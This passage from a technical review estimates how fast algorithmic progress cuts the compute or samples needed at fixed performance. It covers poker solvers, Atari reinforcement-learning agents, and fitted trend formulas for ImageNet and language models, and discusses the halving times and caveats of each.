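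Later CFR variants are faster still, but their speedups are hard to multiply together because each variant's advantage differs from game to game. Doing so would require a shared set of games and a shared target accuracy. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* describes a method that gives early rounds less weight and outperformed CFR+ in every game tested. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm, in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, name that method and Predictive CFR+ as the fastest in practice before their own, which varies the weighting as the computation proceeds. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speedup from compiling the game into a fixed program for a GPU. This speedup comes from better use of the chip, so it is little evidence about how much arithmetic CFR needs.

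### No-limit poker programs

In no-limit poker, players can bet any amount, and the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ states. Programmers used to group similar situations, solve the resulting smaller game and store the solution as a table. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) identifies search during play as the breakthrough that let programs beat people.

Most of the compute figures below come from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018). The figure for Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at the two-player game, comes from *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026).

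| Program | Core-hours before play | Searches during play | Results, in mbb per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8, 2016 competition winner | about 2 million | No | Beat Slumbot by 36 ± 12 |
| DeepStack, 2017 | over 1 million | Yes | Beat professionals who weren't specialists in this form of poker |
| Libratus, 2017 | over 15 million | In the second half of a hand | Beat top professionals by 147 ± 77 and Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 |
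| Slumbot, 2018 competition winner | about 250,000 | No | Lost to Baby Tartanian8 |
| Modicum, 2018 | 700 | Yes | Beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 5 and Slumbot by 11 ± 9 |

Baby Tartanian8 and Modicum are the pair closest to equal strength. Two years later, Modicum won narrowly with about 2,900 times less compute before play, so the formula gives a halving time of about two months. But Baby Tartanian8 looks up its moves in a table, while Modicum computes many of its moves during the hand. Without this search, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 mbb per hand, so the ratio partly reflects compute that moved from training to play.

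Modicum's search uses little compute, so most of the saving remains. It takes an average of 20 seconds per hand on a four-core processor, or 80 core-seconds. At that rate, it would have to play about 90 million hands before its total compute matched the 2 million core-hours used for Baby Tartanian8.

Modicum's search takes little compute because it stops partway through a hand, which is harder in poker than in chess. A chess program can stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, but a poker position has no single value because its worth depends on how the opponent plays from there. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors where any game won or lost with scissors counts double. The best strategy plays rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays that way, every choice is worth zero, so a search that uses those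 values can't find the right mix. Modicum's search lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand, ten after the first betting round and four after the second, so Modicum needs a strategy that does well against all of them.

DeepStack also stopped its searches early, but it trained a network to estimate values for every combination of beliefs the players might hold about each other's cards. Brown and colleagues say DeepStack took more compute to train because that task is harder. DeepStack and Modicum can't form a pair either, because DeepStack's results are against people and nobody has shown it beating earlier programs.

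The ratio of Libratus's training compute to Pluribus's isn't a reduction at fixed performance, because the two programs never had to reach the same level at the same task. The same researchers built both, two years apart, but Pluribus played at a table of six, whereas Libratus had a single opponent. *PokerGPT* (2024) describes Pluribus as an extension of Libratus to the larger game. The six-player game is also a different kind of problem, because CFR's guarantee of approaching an equilibrium applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

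Recent programs make training compute even harder to compare. Li and colleagues gave general-purpose language models a library of poker advice written by expert players. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost to the strong commercial program GTOWizard by 57 ± 21 mbb per hand, compared with 132 ± 25 without it. Slumbot had lost to GTOWizard by 194 ± 41, so GPT-5.5 with the advice is probably stronger than Slumbot, although the two haven't played each other. Li and colleagues call their system training-free because it needed no poker-specific training. If only poker-specific training counts, the efficiency gain over Slumbot's 250,000 core-hours is infinite. GPT-5.5's full training almost certainly used more compute than Slumbot's, but it also gave the model all its other abilities, and there is no obvious way to decide poker's share.

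## Atari sample needs read from published learning curves

Atari games have a longer record of efficiency at fixed performance than Dota 2, poker or modern Go, because most groups that build game-playing agents test them on the same Atari games and publish how scores rose during training. But the record is in samples, so it doesn't directly measure savings in compute.

The games run on the Arcade Learning Environment, a simulator of the Atari 2600 console. The agent receives the screen as pixels and picks one of up to 18 joystick actions. The standard test covers 57 games, and researchers usually report the median human-normalized score, which a few games with very high scores can't distort. The human reference is a professional tester who practiced each game for about two hours. That is a modest standard, since human world records have a median normalized score of 4,400%.

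### Matching an earlier agent with fewer frames

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used the published training curves of 13 agents. For each one, Dorner read off how many frames of play it needed to reach the final median score of an older agent. The four older agents that served as baselines were:

- DQN, the 2015 neural network that learned to estimate the value of each action from pixels
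- Double DQN (DDQN), which corrects DQN's habit of overestimating those values
- Dueling DQN, which estimates the value of a situation separately from the value of each action in it
- C51, which predicts a whole distribution of future scores instead of an average

Dorner then recorded the lowest frame count achieved as of each paper's publication date and fitted an exponential to those values. Suppose agents published in months 0, 12, 24 and 36 needed 200, 100, 150 and 50 million frames. The exponential would be fitted to 200, 100, 100 and 50, and the repeated 100, which reflects a year without progress, would flatten the curve. Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet series includes only record-setting systems, a rule that would exclude the third agent.

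The first results column below gives Dorner's main estimates, which round to 11, 10, 15 and 18 months. The other columns show different fits to the same data. One uses only record-setting results, and the last two treat the best result as a continuous line that runs to a chosen end date.

| Baseline to match | Every publication date | Records only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
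|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 months | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| DDQN | 9.9 months | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 months | 14 | 13.8 | 17 |
| C51 | 17.8 months | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The C51 row provides very little information about the rate of progress because the record for matching C51 changed only once in three years. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how the method treats the long period without change. The other rows are steadier and reasonably support a halving time of roughly a year.

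Harder baselines gave slower progress here, whereas stricter thresholds on ImageNet gave faster progress. The dates probably explain this. A series that starts with C51 can't begin before 2017, and the best sample efficiency on the full 57 games dates from 2018, so most of the series covers a period of stagnation. Dorner found no improvement on the full benchmark in 2020. Progress had also stalled in 2016, and gains were only marginal for more than a year and a half between Dueling DQN and C51. C51's approach then led to a run of quick improvements.

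### Noise and missing tuning

The frame counts are less precise than their reported decimals. Scores fluctuate during training, and Dorner recorded the first point at which a curve reached the target, so a brief spike can make the count too low. Some plots were too coarse to read without interpolation. The curves also rarely reached the final scores reported in the same papers, and the shortfall was second largest for DQN. If DQN's curve is too low, later agents match it too early and progress looks faster than it was.

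Dorner didn't rerun the agents, so none were tuned to reach the baseline quickly. Most designers tuned for the final score after 200 million frames. If they came to care more about sample efficiency over the years, some of the measured progress reflects that change in goals. However, missing results probably made progress look slower. Dorner couldn't obtain training curves for DeepMind's MuZero, which reached a median score of 731% after 200 million frames in 2019 and would probably have shortened the halving times.

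Dorner applied the same method to simulated robots that learn to walk, run or spin objects. When the agent receives the simulator's internal state, such as the positions of the joints, the halving times range from 5 to 24 months and average 11. When it learns from pixels, they range from 4 to 9 months and average 5. The halving time for a single task can vary widely with the score chosen. For a one-legged hopping robot, it was 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at 3,000.

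The shortest of these times can't last. Dorner calculates that if the trend continued, an agent would need only one sample to reach a score of 400 on a walking task learned from pixels within six and a half years, around early 2027. At a halving every 4.5 months, that is about 17 halvings, or a roughly 160,000-fold reduction in samples. An agent almost certainly can't learn to walk from one sample, so the exponential trend has to break down well before then. The trend also rests on little more than two years of data, since the pixel benchmark dates only from 2018.

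### Fewer samples, more updates

An Atari agent's training compute is roughly:

samples × updates per sample × compute per update

An update is one adjustment of the network. DQN stores its past experience in a replay buffer. After every four steps of play, it draws 32 stored steps at random and updates its network on them, so it makes a quarter of an update per step. A designer can raise this ratio, and the agent then learns more from the same experience.

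Suppose a new agent needs half as many steps as one published a year earlier, but makes one update per step instead of one every four steps. The sample-halving time is 12 months, but learning takes twice as much compute if both agents use the same network.

Something close to this happened with Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines six improvements to DQN. SimPLe, an agent introduced in 2019, learns a model of each game and then trains mostly inside that model. According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), this approach is appealing because the agent needs the real game only to build the model and can then practice in simulation. SimPLe generated at least 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones, and its designers reported much better sample efficiency than Rainbow's.

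Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, suspected that the gain came from the extra updates. Simulated steps add no real information beyond the play that produced the model, but they give the agent far more chances to learn from it. Kielak raised Rainbow's updates from one every four steps to eight per step, a 32-fold increase, and adjusted a few related settings. After 100,000 steps of play, the retuned Rainbow had a median score of 20.4%, against 10.2% for SimPLe and 2.3% for the version of Rainbow that SimPLe's designers had used for comparison. The retuned Rainbow and SimPLe each scored higher in half of the 26 games. SimPLe took more than three weeks to train, while the retuned Rainbow finished within a day on eight processor cores.

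Kielak also ran standard Rainbow for longer, so we can estimate how samples and compute changed at the same score. Rainbow's median score across games is about 12 to 15% after one million steps and 63 to 75% after two million, so it passed 20.4% between those two points.

| | Standard Rainbow | Retuned Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of play to reach a median of about 20% | 1 to 2 million | 100,000 |
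| Updates per step | 0.25 | 8, after the first 20,000 steps |
| Total updates | about 250,000 to 500,000 | about 640,000 |

The retuned agent needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples but about 1.3 to 2.6 times as many updates of the same network. Even a tenfold reduction from 2017 to 2020 means that the number of samples needed halved about every nine months, while the compute needed to reach that score increased.

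A milder version of the same change also worked. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) gave Rainbow one update per step, and it matched SimPLe's 100,000-step performance after 70,000 steps. Their agent replayed 3.2 million stored samples, while SimPLe generated 15.2 million simulated ones, and drawing a stored sample takes less compute than generating a new one. They point out that a perfect model produces the same updates as replay if the agent uses it only from situations it has already met. A model becomes more useful when the agent plans ahead with it.

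Kielak found a similar pattern at 2.5 million steps. A method that replays whole episodes backwards beat standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but beat a DQN with four times the usual number of updates on only 14.

Dorner credits this kind of retuning with a more than tenfold gain in sample efficiency when data is limited, and sees the two retuned agents as a sign of new attention to small samples more than of new ideas. That seems right, since both agents depend on a 2017 algorithm. Their results are on a different benchmark from the main series, so they don't distort the 11-month figure.

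For that main series, converting samples to compute probably changes the trend less. DQN and Rainbow both made one update every four steps, and Dorner notes that the DQN variants behind most of the records used networks of about the same size. The extra compute per sample was therefore usually far below 32-fold. As an illustration, if the samples needed halve every 11 months, they halve 3.8 times in three and a half years. If compute per sample doubled over the same period, the compute needed halved only 2.8 times, or about once every 15 months.

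### Frames used by the largest projects

The sample needs of the best agents fell while the largest projects used far more samples. Dorner found that the frames per game in the most ambitious projects rose 450-fold between 2015 and 2020, from 200 million to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is an increase from 38.6 days of play to 47.6 years. (Dorner prints the first figure as hours, but the arithmetic gives days.)

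Training didn't take longer, because developers ran many simulators in parallel on more and better hardware.

| Agent | Published | Frames per game | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours |

MuZero processed frames 1,900 times as fast as DQN, but it ran on tens of Google's TPU chips, so little of that speedup is evidence of better algorithms.

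Dorner separated the effect of extra samples by tracking the best median score at 200 million frames and the best score at any number of frames. The score at 200 million frames doubled every 23 months, and the unrestricted score doubled every 12. Dorner infers that about half of the progress came from using more samples and the rest from better algorithms and more compute per sample. Few agents set records in either series, so the split is approximate.

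Atari frames cost very little to generate because a single simulator can produce more than 6,000 a second, or 200 million in about nine hours. The main reason to care about sample counts in themselves is that real robots can't speed up their movements like this and may break while they learn. Designers of Atari agents could often save money by using more frames and fewer updates.

### Human-level scores from two hours of play

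Since 2019, much of the work on sample efficiency has used the Atari 100k benchmark, which came out of the SimPLe project. The agent plays each of 26 games for 100,000 steps. Each step is one action lasting four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, about as long as the human tester practiced.

EfficientZero, a more sample-efficient version of MuZero, was the first agent to beat the human reference on both the median and the mean. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports a median of 116% and a mean of 190%. DQN, with 500 times as many frames, had a median of 96% and a mean of 220% on the same games. Judged by the median, the number of samples needed fell 500-fold between February 2015 and November 2021, halving every nine months, slightly faster than Dorner's 11. EfficientZero's mean was still slightly below DQN's, and it outscored the human on only 14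 of the 26 games. It also scored far above retuned Rainbow's 20%, so extra updates don't explain all the gains from learned models.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which reaches human level on this benchmark without a model of the game. The paper measures performance as the average over the middle half of all runs, which is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. BBF reached human level with a fifth as many samples as its immediate predecessor, SR-SPR. It makes eight updates per step, like retuned Rainbow, and its network has 15 layers, each four times the usual width. An agent that learns this intensively from so little play tends to overfit to its early experience, so BBF periodically resets parts of its network, moving some layers halfway towards random values.

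Later agents have mostly kept the sample budget and changed something else. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends the method to simulated robots and again reports superhuman Atari play from two hours of experience. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110.4% using one model for all 26 games. The model is half the size of the collection it replaces and trains in about 3.5 hours per game. The benchmark fixes the number of samples and measures how scores improve, so neither result is a new halving of the samples needed. Extending Dorner's series would require reading from each agent's learning curve how many steps it needed to reach a fixed score, as the BBF team did for theirs.

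There is some evidence for larger budgets as well. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) came close to Rainbow's original median score with a twentieth of the data. That is a halving of the data needed every 11 months over the four years since Rainbow, the same rate as Dorner's estimate for matching DQN. This suggests that the lack of new records after 2018 partly reflected what people chose to work on.

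Sample needs fell much faster after Agent57, DeepMind's 2020 agent that beat the human reference on all 57 games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski et al., 2023) describes a successor that cut the experience needed by a factor of 200. Measured to the paper's conference publication in May 2023, the halving time is five months. But Agent57 was the first system to beat the reference on every game, so this pair probably overstates the pace, as the Go and Dota 2 pairs do.

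### Doubts about low-data comparisons

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that much of the work on the 100,000-step benchmark chose the wrong baselines. Researchers compared new agents with Rainbow and its relatives because they assumed that the best algorithm at 200 million frames would also be the best at 400,000. Korkmaz trained seven older algorithms on the benchmark with identical settings, and their ranking differed from the one at 200 million frames.

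| Algorithm | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% |
| Double Q-learning | 9.2% | 31.7% |
| Prioritized replay | 8.4% | 27.9% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% |
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% |

C51, QR-DQN and IQN all predict distributions of future scores. This helps when data is plentiful, but the distributions take many samples to learn. Korkmaz proves a version of this for a simplified setting, where a smaller, less accurate model does better with few samples and a larger one does better with many. The experiments support this on the median, but on the mean, C51 and double Q-learning slightly outperform the dueling network.

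Including the missing baseline changes the size of some published gains. DrQ, an agent that trains on slightly altered copies of each screen, builds on the dueling network. Its reported improvement over van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned Rainbow was 82%. Its improvement over the plain dueling network is 11%, and in a later reproduction it did worse than the dueling network. However, Korkmaz used DrQ's own settings for these runs, so the dueling network's 23% reflects a 2016 design with 2020 tuning, and nobody would have measured it in 2016.

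Korkmaz also objects to the choice of games. The SimPLe team picked the 26 from the full set partly because SimPLe or Rainbow did well on them. This would tend to favor similar agents, which is another reason not to extend Dorner's 57-game series with results from the 26 games.

### Estimating the compute

EfficientZero and BBF offer the closest thing to a compute comparison at equal performance. They score about the same after 100,000 steps, so there is no progress between them when measured by samples. But BBF needs at most a quarter of the A100 GPU hours, or about six per game. A saving of at least fourfold in roughly a year and a half implies a halving time of about nine months or less. This is a rough estimate because GPU hours don't exactly track the number of operations, and EfficientZero's search during play may be harder to run efficiently than BBF's plain network updates.

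Compared with DQN, BBF used 500 times fewer frames but probably took at least as much arithmetic to train. DQN made 12.5 million updates, about 16 times as many as BBF's roughly 800,000. But widening a convolutional layer fourfold, as BBF does, multiplies its arithmetic by about 16, and BBF has 15 convolutional layers to DQN's three.

BBF was designed to use more compute to save samples, so that comparison doesn't show that compute efficiency stagnated for eight years. An agent designed to save compute would play more and update its network less. Schmidt and Schmied aimed to reduce data, compute and training time together, and their agent takes 7.5 hours on one GPU. Calculating a halving time from that result would require counting the arithmetic operations their agent and Rainbow each need to reach the same score.

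## Fitted trends for ImageNet and language models, 2012 to 2023

Published AI systems differ in size, training compute and score, so most have no counterpart at the same level of performance. Two studies by Epoch, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, each fit one formula to results from many systems. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet in 2022, and Ho and colleagues did it for language models in 2024.

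### Reading a halving time from two coefficients

In its simplest form, a scaling law with the date added is:

performance = f(a + α_compute × ln(compute) + α_year × t)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, a is a constant, and f is a rising curve. A computer searches for the coefficients that best reproduce the published scores. Doubling the compute then adds α_compute × ln 2 to the sum in brackets, and a year of better algorithms adds α_year. The halving time is the ratio of the two:

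T = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year, in years

Like Grace's chess estimate, this method counts any improvement over time that the compute term doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. If the compute coefficient is too low, the yearly coefficient will usually be too high, and both errors make the estimated halving time too short.

### The ImageNet formula

Erdil and Besiroglu modelled top-1 accuracy as the product of two terms:

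accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_compute × ln(compute) + α_year × t

D = β₁ + β_data × ln(images) + β_year × t

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, a network with unlimited compute can't do better than σ(D), the limit set by its training images. Erdil and Besiroglu count years from 2012 and measure compute and images relative to AlexNet, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet.

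| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| α_year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| β₁ | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |
| β_year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |

For AlexNet, the formula predicts an accuracy of σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856 = 60.7%, while the actual accuracy was about 63%. Doubling AlexNet's compute would raise the predicted accuracy to 62.5%. A year of algorithmic progress, acting only through the compute term, would instead raise it to 63.4%.

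A doubling adds 0.154 × 0.693 = 0.107 to C, and a year adds 0.159. Algorithmic progress therefore amounts to 0.159 / 0.107, or about 1.5, halvings a year, which is one every 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's published figure is 8.95 months because they averaged over many bootstrap refits, each on a random resample of the networks, and a few resamples with very long halving times raise the average. The 95% interval is 3.55 to 25.4 months.

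They also express the same result as an expansion of the effective compute budget by about 101% a year. This figure is in log points, so it means growth by a factor of about 2.7 a year rather than a doubling. Their interval for this rate, 25 to 215%, converts to halving times of 4 to 34 months, so even the upper limit of 25 months is uncertain.

### Which networks went into the fit

The dataset contains 124 networks, with at most three from any one paper. Few papers report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu mostly calculated it from the network's design, the number of images and the number of epochs. For some networks, they multiplied the training time by the peak speed of the chips and an assumed utilization rate, often 30%.

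They excluded re-implementations of older networks because they found the reported performance unreliable. A re-implementation can also benefit from software newer than the original, so its date would no longer match its algorithms. They also excluded networks found by automated design search, because such networks probably respond differently to extra compute and because including them would mean deciding whether to count the compute used for the search.

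Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula with six coefficients and a noise term to only about a hundred networks. Without constraints, the fit gave unrealistic values for the effect of data in about 5% of the resampled datasets, so they added a mild penalty on coefficients far from zero. They also found that quite different sets of coefficients can fit almost equally well. The formula has a single constant rate of progress because most of the networks come from the later years, and they warn readers not to take this as evidence that the pace really was constant.

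### Dividing the credit

The formula can also be used to divide the improvement between two networks into shares for algorithms, compute and data. These shares depend on the order in which you change the inputs, because extra compute helps a weak network more than one that better algorithms have already improved. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore use Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over all possible orders.

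From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the gain and compute for 35%. From the later ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which was trained on far more images, algorithms account for only 25%, compute for 50% and data for 25%. Epoch's summary of the study (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, gives a rough overall split of 45% algorithms, 45% compute and 10% data.

The formula assumes a constant halving time, so the share of improvement from algorithms can only fall because researchers increased compute and data faster, or because the accuracy curve flattened. The falling share therefore isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed. Shares and halving times can change independently, and only the halving time measures how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed.

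### Why retraining gives 16 months and fitting gives nine

Hernandez and Brown also measured progress on ImageNet, by retraining networks, but found a halving time of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the difference from their own estimate, but neither seems to account for much of it. The first is that Hernandez and Brown used a low accuracy threshold, but Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months at almost the same accuracy.

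Their second explanation is that retraining misses improvements in the software that runs networks on GPUs, because an old network rerun with today's faster libraries benefits too. But a faster library does the same arithmetic in less time, and both studies mostly count arithmetic operations, so it would reduce the compute estimate only for networks whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time. Retraining can help old networks in other ways, such as the better initial settings in Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet, and this probably lengthens Hernandez and Brown's halving time a little.

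A more likely explanation is that compute and time rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose the compute used by ImageNet networks had grown by exactly the same factor every year, g log points. Then ln(compute) would equal a constant plus g × t, and the formula would contain only one yearly trend:

α_year + α_compute × g

Any pair of coefficients with the same sum would fit equally well. The real data allow an estimate only because some networks in each year used much more compute than others. Even so, the estimate can shift a long way with little loss of fit. The table shows how far, assuming for illustration that compute doubled every year. Each row has the same total trend as the published coefficients, and every value is inside the published intervals.

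| α_compute | α_year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.196 | 4 months |
| 0.154 | 0.159 | 8 months |
| 0.220 | 0.113 | 16 months |

Errors in the compute estimates bias the result towards the top row. When an input is noisy, its fitted effect tends to be too small, and some of its true effect tends to be attributed to other inputs that rose at the same time, in this case the date. Estimates differ substantially even for AlexNet, the most famous network in the set. Erdil and Besiroglu put its training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while Hernandez and Brown used 2.7 × 10¹⁷.

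Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy also misses some of the gains that newer designs offer at their intended scale, so some of the difference may be real. According to the Epoch summary, 16 months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months, so the results don't conflict. For a low accuracy target, the 16-month figure is safer because it comes from direct measurements. The fitted figure covers more networks and higher accuracies, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

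### Language models and their two inputs

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers and could use about 231 of them. They also evaluated 25 models themselves. The scores come from three standard collections of text, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which contain Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. A language model predicts each next word or word fragment (token), and its perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, so lower is better. The model's loss, L, is the natural logarithm of its perplexity.

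Their formula has one term for the model's size and another for its training data:

L = exp(a − α_param × ln N − α_year × t) + exp(b − β_data × ln D − β_year × t)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training set. The first term is the error from the model being too small, and the second is the error from having too little data. The constants a and b differ between the three text collections, but the other coefficients are the same for all three.

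A simpler formula that uses only total compute fitted the data badly. It treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as equal to one with 10¹² of each, because the product is the same. This matters in practice because the ratio of parameters to training tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude in the dataset. The compute-only formula gave halving times of one to five months, and when Ho and colleagues used it to predict models left out of the fit, its average squared error was about 15 times that of their preferred formula.

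Each input has its own halving time, calculated as in the ImageNet study:

T_N = ln 2 × α_param / α_year

T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^(−1)

In the first version of the study, from March 2024, α_param is 0.068 and α_year is 0.004, which makes T_N nearly 12 years. β_data is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036, which makes T_D 9.2 months. These give a T_C of 8.7 months, close to the published median from resampling of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

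Nearly all the measured progress in language therefore comes through the data term, whereas on ImageNet it came mostly through the compute term. This contrast is weakly supported, because neither α_year nor β_year is significantly different from zero by itself, as resamples that raise one lower the other. The combined rate is more certain, since about 95% of the resamples give positive progress overall.

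Adding the date to the formula removes roughly a quarter of the squared error left after accounting for size and data. The average squared error on models left out of the fit was 0.049 for the preferred formula, compared with at least 0.063 with no allowance for algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from the transformer. In the later version of their paper, presented at NeurIPS, they allowed transformers a proportionally lower loss than other designs and estimated the reduction at about 5.4%. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the largest models at the time, that equals a 9.6-fold increase in compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), which they equate with almost two years of ordinary progress. Hernandez and Brown found a much larger 61-fold reduction in compute for translation, but they compared a complete transformer system with one from three years earlier,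 so their figure includes other improvements.

### Eight months in two versions

Ho and colleagues corrected errors in their data for the conference version, and the same preferred formula then gave a central estimate of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. The abstract still says about eight months, which is the number people repeat. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that its author heavily revised in February 2026, cites the eight-month figure alongside two other estimates.

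The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions, which differed in whether the rates or scaling coefficients could vary between text collections, and whether progress could act through model size, data or both. They first pooled the ten best-performing fits and got a median doubling time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6. For the conference version, they instead pooled one fit from each type of formula to better reflect the disagreement between types. This gave a median of 7.5 months and a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5, which is wider than the earlier 95% interval.

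Another choice is how to count training data when a model has trained on the same text several times. Ho and colleagues used the size of the dataset, but they also tried counting every token the model processed, with repeats counted either in full or with diminishing returns. Many papers don't report how many passes the model made, so Ho and colleagues either dropped those models or assumed a single pass. The table gives medians and 95% intervals in months.

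| Definition of training data | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dataset (preferred) | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Tokens processed, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens processed, one pass assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns, unknown cases dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
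| Diminishing returns, one pass assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

A negative halving time means that models needed more compute over time to reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues distrust the rows that count every token at full value, because some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes over the same text and repeats soon stop helping. But data corrections changed the third row from 9.1 months to 1.7, so this estimate depends heavily on a few entries. Every row moved towards faster progress, and all the conference medians are below the eight months in the abstract.

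Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress sped up by fitting one rate before a cutoff year and another after it, using cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. The transformer came out that year, so a jump would make sense. However, a real and lasting acceleration in 2017 should also show up fairly clearly with a 2016 or 2018 cutoff, and it doesn't. The data before 2017 are also sparse. Ho and colleagues conclude that they have no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and add that their test is too weak to detect a smaller one.

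### Better text or better algorithms

The formula includes the number of tokens but not their quality. If developers replace a set of web pages with a cleaner one of the same size, the loss falls and the fit attributes the gain to β_year. This problem is especially serious for the language estimate, because nearly all its measured progress comes from β_year. Ho and colleagues say they can't distinguish better data from better use of data.

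Changes in testing can have the same effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, and several one-time changes were at least that large:

- Undoing the odd formatting in WikiText-103 improved perplexity by about 10%.
- Switching from whole words to word fragments lowered it by about 30% for one older network, or more than three years' worth of progress.
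- Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut one model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59.

Longer contexts, which let a model use more of the preceding text, may also have reduced the loss each year, by 10 to 60% as much as algorithms did. Longer contexts required better algorithms, so whether to count this reduction as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition.

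Ho and colleagues argue that year-to-year changes in testing are too small to explain a steady 10% a year. Two checks give this some support. Adjusting for vocabulary size gave a halving time of 5.5 months, and including only models trained on a collection's training text but not its test text gave 5.7 months, both close to 6.1. These results make it unlikely that inconsistent testing produced the whole trend, but neither check accounts for improvements in the quality of the training text.

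The other confounder is compute, because developers of language models, like those working on ImageNet, introduced better algorithms and bigger training runs at the same time. Ho and colleagues list this among the study's main limitations. Direct comparisons between models, which don't rely on the fit, show slower progress. In the conference version, they estimated how much compute later models needed to match two older ones, and got halving times of 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi, a later transformer variant. Few models qualified for either comparison. But on ImageNet, too, direct comparisons at a fixed score gave a halving time about twice as long as the fitted one. The fits may overstate progress in both fields, though two examples are too few to be sure.

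### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. They get this by applying their pooled halving time of 7.5 months to all 108 months, which gives 14.4 halvings. Because the halving time is in the exponent, a small difference in it changes the total greatly.

| Source of the halving time | Months | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
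| Preferred formula, conference version | 6.1 | 210,000 |
| All formulas pooled, conference version | 7.5 | 22,000 |
| Preferred formula, first version | 8.4 | 7,400 |
| Models matching Megatron-LM | 11.7 | 600 |
| Models matching ALiBi | 16.6 | 90 |

The last two rows extrapolate comparisons of a few years to nine years, so they are no more reliable than the others. The 90% interval for the pooled estimate is even less informative. Its slow end, 22.5 months, gives a 28-fold gain, and its fast end gives an impossible 20-digit gain. Ho and colleagues advise skepticism about the fastest halving times.

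"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" combines the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency with a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute, for a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 42% of that increase. The paper's Shapley analysis attributes a smaller share of the improvement in performance to algorithms, between 5 and 40%, and the rest to larger models and datasets.

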